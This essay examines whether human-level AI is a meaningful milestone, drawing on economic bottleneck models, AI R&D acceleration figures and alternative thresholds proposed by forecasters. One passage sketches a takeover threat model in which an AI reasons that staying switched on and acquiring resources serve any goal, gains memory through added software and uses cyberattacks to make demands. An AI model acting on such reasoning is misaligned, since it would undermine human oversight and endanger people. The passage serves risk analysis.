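In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd accepts that breadth and skill are both matters of degree, so any line between AGI and lesser AI is partly arbitrary. Todd still sees a reason to draw it at human level. AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive. AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently and would be more like an expansion of the workforce or even a new species.

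Electricity, computers and the internet changed daily life enormously, but Todd points out that economic growth stayed at about 2% a year. These tools need people to use them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do the users' work too, a company could expand its workforce by buying more computers, and Todd thinks growth might then become explosive.

Pay could also start to fall once AI reaches human level. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several essential tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can do the others with more care, so pay can rise as machines do more of the job. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, discusses Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents might spend the whole day on strategy,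 although Gans notes that the firm might employ fewer lawyers instead. If AI can also do the last 10%, the lawyer has no remaining tasks to spend that time on.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for AI that can manage without people in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would reach it when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This would take a huge range of abilities, from mining quartz to repairing power lines. An AI that killed everyone before reaching the milestone would eventually shut down too, so the milestone is closely tied to the risk of human extinction. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years.

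This milestone comes too late for other dangers. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for some physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more relevant to policy. One example is the number of people needed to keep a given population of AIs running.

The change from tool to worker may also happen one job at a time. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI is already becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. A company that can use AI programmers has a larger workforce even if AI can't do plumbing. Todd therefore needs to explain why AI with every ability would be so different from AI with 99% of them.

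### Why the last task can matter most

Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a piece of work and does it s times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. The people's part takes 1 − f of the original time and the AI's part takes f/s, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run one step at a time. The table shows the results for AI at three speeds.

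| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If AI does 99% of a project that would need 1,000 hours of human work, and does it at 1,000 times human speed, it finishes its 990 hours of work in 59 minutes. A person still needs ten hours to do the rest, so the AI is idle for more than nine-tenths of the project, and making it faster would barely shorten the project.

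If AI works s times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work multiplies the overall speed by 0.99 + 0.01s. The speed rises by 9% if the AI is ten times as fast as people, about doubles at 100 times, and increases about elevenfold at 1,000 times. So the further AI has overshot human level at everything else, the more the last task matters. Overshoot therefore makes human level a more important milestone here, although the overshoot argument is meant to show that the milestone is empty.

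We can expect the last tasks to count for more than the first for other reasons too. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the observation that doing one task makes people better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster may then add little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds more. Output rises further if machines can learn on the job and do a wider range of tasks than any one person, as an AI with every human ability could. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may suddenly automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly.

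The jump in the table depends on the AI also doing the last task 1,000 times as fast as a person. If it only matches people at that task, in both speed and quality, the project still takes 11 hours and reaching human level makes no noticeable difference. The gain then comes gradually, as the AI gets faster. A sudden jump is more likely if the AI was already fast enough and lacked only the skill. That could easily be true of deciding which experiment to run next, but a robot that has just learned to change a bandage may do it no faster than a nurse.

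### Weak links in the economy

Economists call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and disagree about how long these tasks will restrain growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which people or machines do each of a fixed set of tasks. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only finite output. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

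They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks. If those tasks account for a share c of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put the share for all cognitive work at a third, so infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by just under 20%.

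That second figure is probably too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that other models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values give a gain of 50% to about 130%. Jones and Tonetti's calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the freed office workers add nothing. If they all moved to physical work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%. Even that gain would be tiny compared with the infinite productivity that produced it.

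When Jones and Tonetti let the share of automated tasks grow over time in their model, economic growth explodes only if machines can eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. This is probably the best economic support for treating human level as a milestone.

The model gives less support to the idea of a milestone that people could watch for. In the version that continues historical trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the paths with and without full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. In a faster version, where the whole economy improves as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth also doesn't jump when a machine takes over a task. Firms switch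 when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

History gives the weak-links view some support. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet the period's new technologies left long-run US growth unchanged, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes. But Jones and Tonetti got those percentages by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that across private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. That minimum falls to 0.1 if automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

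Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, about three times the figure in Jones and Tonetti's faster version. It attributes almost all of this disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. It puts this at around 2030, while Jones's slower version implies the 2040s or later. After that, it argues, the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy, so the slow improvement of human workers would no longer hold the economy back. These enormously different forecasts depend on when something very like human-level AI arrives, which is a good reason to keep forecasting that date.

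Bayesian Investor excludes tasks that economic growth doesn't need, possibly including professional sport and dementia care. AI could fail at these forever without slowing the economy much, so the milestone in this dispute doesn't cover everything a person can do.

Another reply is that weak links will attract more effort to automate them. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas Coey expects firms to direct their research at whatever is holding them back. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which machines eventually do every task, given its assumptions. If these replies are right, the last tasks could be automated sooner, but they would be no less important.

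Even if the benefits of AI don't arrive until the last weak link is fixed, the harms can come sooner. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and helps someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. Breaking one essential link can damage the whole chain, so an attacker doesn't need an AI that can also do unrelated jobs such as teaching kindergarten. The bottleneck argument therefore gives governments no reason to wait for human-level AI before preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

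### Working around a missing ability

The formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, but people often change the work to avoid a step that machines can't do. Dockers used to pack loose crates, sacks and barrels into ships by hand. No machine ever matched them at this, but shipping companies switched to standard steel boxes that a crane could lift, and most of the dockers' jobs disappeared.

Firms can do something similar with office work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the gains from AI depend on how many steps it can do and how those steps are arranged. If AI can do ten steps in a row, nobody has to check or pass on the work between them, but if those steps alternate with human ones, someone has to keep handing work over. Moving the human steps to the beginning and end could therefore save a lot of time even if AI gains no new ability.

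*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a hospital might reorganise radiology once AI reads the images. The hospital could have one person both talk to other doctors and oversee the AI, or split these tasks between a senior clinician and a specialist. The paper adds that AI can change how firms divide up jobs without automating anything, just by reducing the information people lose when they pass work to each other.

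This weakens the claim that AI needs every human ability before it can transform an industry. But some of the bottleneck remains, because a hospital still needs someone to talk to a frightened patient however it arranges the other work. Defenders of the human-level target can argue that reorganising deals with the easy gaps and leaves the hard ones. The number of hard gaps will differ between industries.

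New tasks also complicate the milestone. In 1900, nobody repaired computers or entered data into spreadsheets. If AI does 95% of today's tasks but people invent new ones to do themselves, the human share of work may stop shrinking. Someone using a fixed list of tasks would then declare that AI had reached human level while many people still had jobs that weren't on the list. If AI could learn any new job as well as a person, it would take the new tasks too, which is a reason to define the milestone by what AI can learn rather than by a list.

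Some bottlenecks would remain even with human-level AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last one is checking the AI's work. If AI does 99% of a process and people have to verify the remaining 1%, the process can go only as fast as they check. Even if AI could do the checking, a hospital, court or regulator could still require a person to do it.

Some delays don't depend on people. Suppose that 1% of the 1,000-hour project is human judgement and another 1% is waiting for a chemical reaction that can't be sped up. With AI doing the rest at 1,000 times human speed, the project goes 48 times as fast as before. Automating the human judgement too raises that to 91 times. The last human task is still worth automating, but doing so makes the project less than twice as fast, compared with 11 times as fast in the simpler example.

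### A jump within one field

AI might also do all the essential tasks in one field long before it can do everything else. The most important case is AI research, because faster progress there would help AI gain every other ability sooner. Todd expects AI could automate AI research before most other jobs.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its work still has bottlenecks. According to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, an estimate Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. People still chose which problems to work on, and Anthropic expects human code review to become the next bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people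 can read it.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

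These three numbers measure different things, but eight times as much code with only twice the progress fits the bottleneck argument. The doubling is also consistent with the formula, which gives that speedup when AI does just over half the work at 100 times human speed. Progress at 20 times the old rate while people still did a tenth of the essential work would be much harder to explain, because the formula then allows at most 10 times.

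Doubling the pace of AI progress may be important enough by itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI has made capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Yet AI is still well short of human level at parts of AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They fail about three-quarters of complex coding tasks that involve the software for running models.

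Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI research could keep accelerating without ever becoming fully automated. In this model, the work that only people can do limits how much research gets done. That limit rises about sixfold each time the human-only share of the work halves. If the share keeps shrinking fast enough, the limit rises faster than new ideas get harder to find, and progress can speed up indefinitely.

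Tadepalli estimates how fast the share is shrinking from METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people. On the central estimates, the share shrinks more than three times as fast as the model requires. In the simulations, which vary all the estimates, the work left to people is the only obstacle to a self-sustaining acceleration in 7% of runs. In 37%, the only obstacle is that the cost of running AI doesn't fall fast enough, and in 49% nothing prevents the acceleration.

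The weak point is the assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length. Choosing a research problem might take an experienced scientist ten minutes, yet it could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If so, AI's progress on longer tasks is a poor guide to how soon the human share will shrink. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could slow research down however good the AI is.

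Other sciences have more work that AI can't do from a computer, such as growing cells in biology. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. They caution that gains in only some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

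The bottleneck argument therefore supports a separate milestone for each kind of work, reached when AI can do every essential task in it. The milestone for AI research might come early, and it wouldn't require AI to do plumbing or write poetry. The economy as a whole has many more essential tasks, so its milestone starts to resemble human-level AI as people usually imagine it.

### People as the yardstick

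Human level has a practical advantage over narrower milestones because almost everyone already has some idea of what a person can do. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra recalls a panel in New York whose moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can "do everything humans can do", was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but Cotra did not. A milestone about the training of language models would take much longer to explain, and fewer people would have an opinion on it.

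However, Cotra doubts that the panellists all understood the question in the same way, because the idea of AGI has been watered down as it became popular. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra writes that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" cognitive tasks very differently. Familiar wording can so create the same "illusion of consensus" among the public as among AI researchers.

People also supply most of the data. A simple count of tasks treats a five-minute report as equal to a five-day one, so Anthropic estimates how long each task would take a person. Its researchers also ask how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the AI's answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's use of AI agents with the cost of human labour. Without knowing how long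 people take and what they are paid, it would be hard to say how much of a job AI does or what that work is worth.

Anthropic has even used human mistakes as a yardstick. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate AI judge compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure for a newer model was 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't show that the newer model has better judgement than a researcher. But the human choices were useful for measuring progress because they stayed the same.

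A unit of measurement can be good without being a good milestone, though. Engineers have rated engines in horsepower since the 18th century without aiming to build an engine that could do everything a horse does. Human hours and wages would be just as useful for measuring AI if people stopped using the term "human-level AI".

Human level also varies, because what people can do depends on their tools and, as one of Todd's readers points out, on how much time they have. Forecasters can deal with this by stating the tools and the time limit, but the milestone then loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

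The vagueness mattered less when human-level AI seemed far away. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has argued that AGI was a useful target when it was still far off. Suppose two reasonable definitions would be met five years apart. Someone in 1980 who expected AI to meet the first in 2050 could treat the gap as a minor detail. But a government in 2026 that thinks the dates may be 2029 and 2034 would have either three years to prepare or eight, depending on the definition.

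## The case for replacing human level with specific thresholds

People mostly care about human-level AI as a stand-in for particular changes, such as AI that speeds up research or could seize power, and critics of the milestone think forecasters should watch for those changes directly. Helen Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud", a spread of related ideas rather than a single point. Fuzziness isn't a fault in itself, since love and justice are fuzzy too, and Toner argues that the term used to be good enough. In the early 2000s each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud, and "AGI" usefully pointed towards something far more capable and general.

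AI has improved unevenly, so it can meet one definition of AGI years before another. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks today's best systems are already AGI by some people's definitions and far from it by others'. One person may use the term for OpenAI's o3 with access to software tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a brain. All three can discuss what will happen "when we get AGI" without noticing that they mean different things.

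In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes researchers who judge such claims very differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. The AI researcher Joscha Bach may agree entirely with him about what the models can do, but thinks AGI still hasn't arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn from much less data.

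Earlier in 2026, four academics went further than OpenAI and argued that AGI is already here. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but think people can recognise clear cases of intelligence without one. That seems right, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide when a law takes effect.

Toner's replacement for "human level" depends on what the speaker means. For people predicting a sudden change, she recommends naming the event that would cause it, and suggests four: fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people, and AI that deserves moral consideration. People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or can say "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to point towards. One of Toner's readers doubts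 that this will last, having already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence.

### What human level stands in for

Human level is a good proxy for a particular change only if the change can't happen before AI reaches human level and would happen once it does. Both conditions are doubtful, partly because AI can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, though grandmasters probably still had a better feel for which positions were promising. By 2023, Go programs had been far better than the best professionals for years, yet the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 out of 15 games by slowly surrounding one of its groups with a large ring of stones. These programs could beat champions without reliably noticing this kind of ring, a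 skill anyone would have listed as necessary. So an AI's failure at some human skill is reassuring only if the danger depends on that skill.

AI doesn't have to match people at every part of research to speed it up. An AI with poor judgement about which experiments to run could compensate by running more of them. If one in five of a good scientist's experiments produces a useful result, but only one in fifty of the AI's does, the AI needs to run ten times as many to match the scientist. This works best when each experiment uses few resources. Experiments in AI research use a lot of computing power, so the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, treats "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) separately from coding. In the model, better coding helps less and less as computing power for experiments runs short.

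Reaching human level doesn't guarantee faster research either. An AI exactly as good as a human researcher, and costing as much, would help a laboratory no more than hiring one more person. A dramatic speed-up would require advantages over people, such as cheap copies and wide knowledge, and enough chips and electricity to use them. Progress could also stall at a technical problem that researchers of human ability can't solve quickly.

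The most useful date to forecast may come before AI can do research alone. AI that can't yet do so could still help people build AI that can, so the important moment might be when full automation becomes achievable.

The ability to take power is even less closely tied to human level. An AI could threaten people without understanding their emotions, just as programs beat strong players at the strategy game StarCraft without understanding them. It would have to work out that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, but that isn't difficult. Something like a lack of memory between sessions may be holding it back, and developers can add memory with ordinary software around the model. It would also need influence over the physical world, but being able to carry out cyberattacks on its own might be enough for it to start making demands.

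Morris and colleagues add that the order in which AI gains its abilities may matter for safety. For example, an AI that became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous while still well below human level overall. The term "human-level" can also make people look for the wrong warning signs. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* suggests that people who aren't sure what human intelligence consists of will assume it includes whatever they think every human brain has, including consciousness. They might then conclude that an AI is harmless because it isn't conscious.

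A single AI with one person's abilities is no more able to overthrow a government than that person is. Thousands of fast copies might be, but then their number and what people let them control would matter more than whether each could do everything a person can.

*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* considers a milestone that addresses this worry directly, a "point of no return" after which people trying to reduce AI risks can no longer do much about them. It warns that human-level AI may arrive after the events that deserve attention, and that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers will certainly arrive after them. But it acknowledges that people may lose this influence gradually, and that anyone forecasting the point of no return has to forecast narrower events first.

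Economic change is a harder case for the critics. AI that could do 80% of jobs, or all office work but no physical work, would be enormously disruptive while falling well short of human level. Explosive growth may be different, because in the weak-links models it requires machines to do every essential task, which is close to human level for the economy as a whole. "Economic transformation" is therefore too vague to replace "human level" by itself. Anyone who uses it should say whether they expect mass unemployment or growth of 30% a year, since AI could cause the first without the second. Even human-level AI might cause neither if it was too expensive for firms to use or the law didn't allow them to use it.

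Human level is worst as a guide to moral status. Most people think the suffering of dogs and pigs matters, though these animals can't do most of what people do, so an AI wouldn't need human abilities to deserve consideration. Nor would having those abilities show that it deserved consideration, because nobody knows how the capacity to suffer relates to ability. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model may describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. But Toner's replacement milestone, AI that is conscious or otherwise worthy of moral status, would be very hard to use in a forecast, because two people could study the same machine for years and still disagree about whether it had reached the milestone.

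### Whether people are a natural yardstick

Human level may not be a natural landmark that would make it special, such as the point where a mind becomes able to learn anything. Ben Goertzel, whose book introduced the term AGI to many researchers, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and other early AGI researchers fully expected machines to go past it, because they saw no reason to think people are as intelligent as anything can be.

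Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what their survival depended on, such as walking and making sense of what they see. People hardly notice these abilities because they come so easily, but engineers have found them much harder to build than the ability to play chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. They think human intelligence feels general only because people can't see most of what they can't do.

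Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

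The reply is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for human level as a milestone. Nearly all possible problems, such as memorising a table of a trillion random numbers, interest no one. The problems people can handle include the ones employers pay them to solve and the ones courts, hospitals and armies rely on them for. An AI that could handle all of those could replace people, even if the range of human abilities is arbitrary and doesn't deserve to be called general.

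Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This avoids testing an endless list of abilities, and it fits an economy in which the tasks keep changing. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and would use separate systems for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

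Goldfeder and colleagues support their claim that specialists beat generalists with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem rules out an AI that is best at everything imaginable, but not one that matches people at everything they do, because human tasks are a small and fairly similar set. They also count a general model as specialised if it sends different questions to different parts of its network. This makes their claim hard to test, since a successful general model could count as evidence for it.

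Superhuman adaptable intelligence has the same difficulty as the milestone it would replace. "Any task humans can do" covers as many tasks as the strictest definition of human-level AI, and the AI has to be able to surpass people at all of them. It also has to learn useful tasks that people can't do, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". Superhuman adaptable intelligence would probably arrive later than human-level AI and be no easier to recognise, though it may be a better goal for researchers.

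### The replacements on offer

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI replace a single threshold with several. Morris and colleagues rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, so they can place a pocket calculator and a chatbot on the same chart. Their lowest level for AI, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and in 2023 they put ChatGPT there. The higher levels use the percentiles described earlier, although Morris and colleagues have since renamed "Virtuoso" as "Exceptional". They compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. To count as Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median fluent, literate adult rather than the median person in the world.

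The levels Morris and colleagues propose also show how far apart familiar definitions of AGI are. They think most earlier definitions fit Competent AGI, at the 50th percentile, and that reaching this level may bring rapid social change. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at the 99th percentile.

Several levels are harder to dispute than a single threshold, because a sceptic can't dismiss all progress by redefining one standard. But someone still has to choose the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks. Those decisions remain tied to DeepMind, which also builds some of the systems that would be graded.

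Transformative AI is a milestone based on AI's effects on the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could do this while lacking many human abilities, for instance by generating hypotheses and designing experiments well enough to speed up science dramatically.

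A milestone of this kind may only be visible afterwards. Nobody in 1770 could have confirmed that an industrial revolution was under way. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists would do to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
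- It can drive the transition itself, for example as autonomous weapons or a system of mass surveillance.

Only the last of these avoids a comparison with people. The term hasn't ended the confusion either. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed set of replacements, a series of milestones from automated coding to superintelligence. The wording of the automated coder milestone below comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the tests come from its forecasting model.

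| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI gets as much coding done alone as human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research without people | An automated coder that also matches the best human researcher's taste |
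| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is far better at research than any person | It is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | After three months' preparation, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those jobs, it is ahead of the best person by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional |

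The automated coder milestone is easier to reach than it sounds, because the test compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Suppose a company produces 10 units of software a day with both, 4 with AI alone and 2 with engineers alone. The company would rather lose the engineers, so the AI qualifies, even though losing them would cut output by 60%. The milestone could arrive while engineers were still well worth paying. The test also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, as the "overall" reading of human-level AI does, but it avoids that reading's vagueness by comparing only one kind of output at one company.

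For the superintelligent researcher, the project measures the gaps in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary. If skill follows a bell curve, about one researcher in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the median. If a company's best researcher is exactly that good, the AI would have to be nine standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach. No such person has ever lived, but even this milestone, which is meant to be far beyond people, is defined by how much they differ from one another.

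### The last task in each field

Most of these replacements therefore still depend on comparisons with people, and each comparison raises a smaller version of the original problem. A superhuman AI researcher has to do everything AI researchers do, so an AI that was a thousand times faster than people at writing code and analysing results but chose worse experiments wouldn't qualify. By the time it did qualify, it would be far better than people at the rest of the job. DeepMind's newer scheme, which tests ten mental faculties separately, makes such gaps visible but doesn't remove them. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

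Several definitions deal with this by allowing exceptions. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, an AI can dominate top human experts while failing at one remote job in 20. This stops a few unusual jobs from delaying the milestone for years. But the allowance treats all jobs as equally important. The missing 5% might be little more than paid hobbies, or they might include the engineering jobs that keep the electricity grid running.

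Triggers for policy have a similar weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends concrete signs that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than 50% of AI research. The second sign is imprecise until someone decides whether to count tasks, hours or wages. And if people did the other half of the research at their usual speed, it would go at most twice as fast, so AI's share alone is a poor measure of the pace.

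Sarma and colleagues sensibly suggest matching each trigger to a decision instead of searching for one perfect trigger. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, for instance when it shifts the balance between hackers and defenders, while policies on jobs can wait for visible effects on employment. They also argue that watching several imperfect signs is better than relying on any single measure. A human-level threshold can't be matched to different decisions in this way, because it gives the same date for all of them.

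Milestones based on real work have another flaw, which Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* calls self-pollution. Many open-source software projects publish a list of requested fixes. The share that AI could complete is a misleading measure of its ability, because once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests from the list. The ones left will be those that AI can't do, so its score will stay near zero however good it becomes. Jobs change in the same way, as workers move to whatever AI still does badly.

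One way to keep AI's own effects on the economy from changing the definition of human level is to fix the date of comparison. Karnofsky used the jobs of 2016, and the AI Futures Project imagines dropping a future AI into the present day. But nobody can run such a test. In 2030 there will be no company from 2025 to put the AI into, so forecasters will have to estimate what would have happened there, and they may well disagree.

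Second Thoughts proposes about a dozen milestones and finds faults in all but two: getting top marks in the Putnam mathematics competition for university students, and walking into a stranger's house and doing the laundry. Both are very clear, but AI has since moved on to mathematics far harder than the Putnam without transforming most people's lives, so clarity isn't enough to make a milestone important.

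A long list of thresholds is also harder to explain than human level. A venture capitalist who admires the AI Futures Project's work commented that many well-educated friends give up on it because of the acronyms. The project still uses "AGI" as a vague term for the whole bundle, and in its 2026 update uses it for AI that dominates top human experts. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet? (later renamed Second Thoughts), argues that people should keep asking when computers will reach human level, even though it is hard to pin down, because the answer affects how they should prepare. Asking this is reasonable for someone who wants a rough idea of how much time is left, but it is much less helpful to someone deciding when to restrict a model that can design viruses.

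The specific thresholds improve on human level mainly in how they decide which tasks to include. The last task an automated coder has to learn still delays the milestone, but it does so because the software can't be finished without it, rather than because somebody put it on a list of human abilities.

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is the clearest example, because it doesn't require AI to match people at anything. AI could be worse than people at repairing power lines if it repaired them fast enough to keep its computers running. The last task to be automated matters more for this threshold than for any other, since a single essential task that AI couldn't do would eventually stop everything. Even so, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI has reached the milestone. Robots would be everywhere and AI would do most of the research, but a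 few people would still be working, and it would be unclear whether AI could replace them.

This milestone also depends on what people let AI do. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as a strength of the definition, and expects the AI industry to adopt such abilities within a couple of years after they become available. If adoption takes decades instead, the date when AI gains an ability may be of little use for predicting when anything changes.

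## The case that no capability threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI adoption to take decades and conclude that AGI is no milestone. They made the argument in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had recently released o3, which some well-known commentators called AGI and others considered a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AGI were as momentous as people expect, it should be obvious when someone had built it. They therefore think sceptics miss the point when they reply to such claims, as they usually do, that nobody agrees on what AGI means.

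### Why AGI would not be like the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be less obvious and less sudden than the atomic bomb, though they think many people imagine the two as alike. The bomb was a milestone for the people building it, partly because nobody could doubt that it worked. It also had immediate effects. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, and Japan announced its surrender less than a week after the second.

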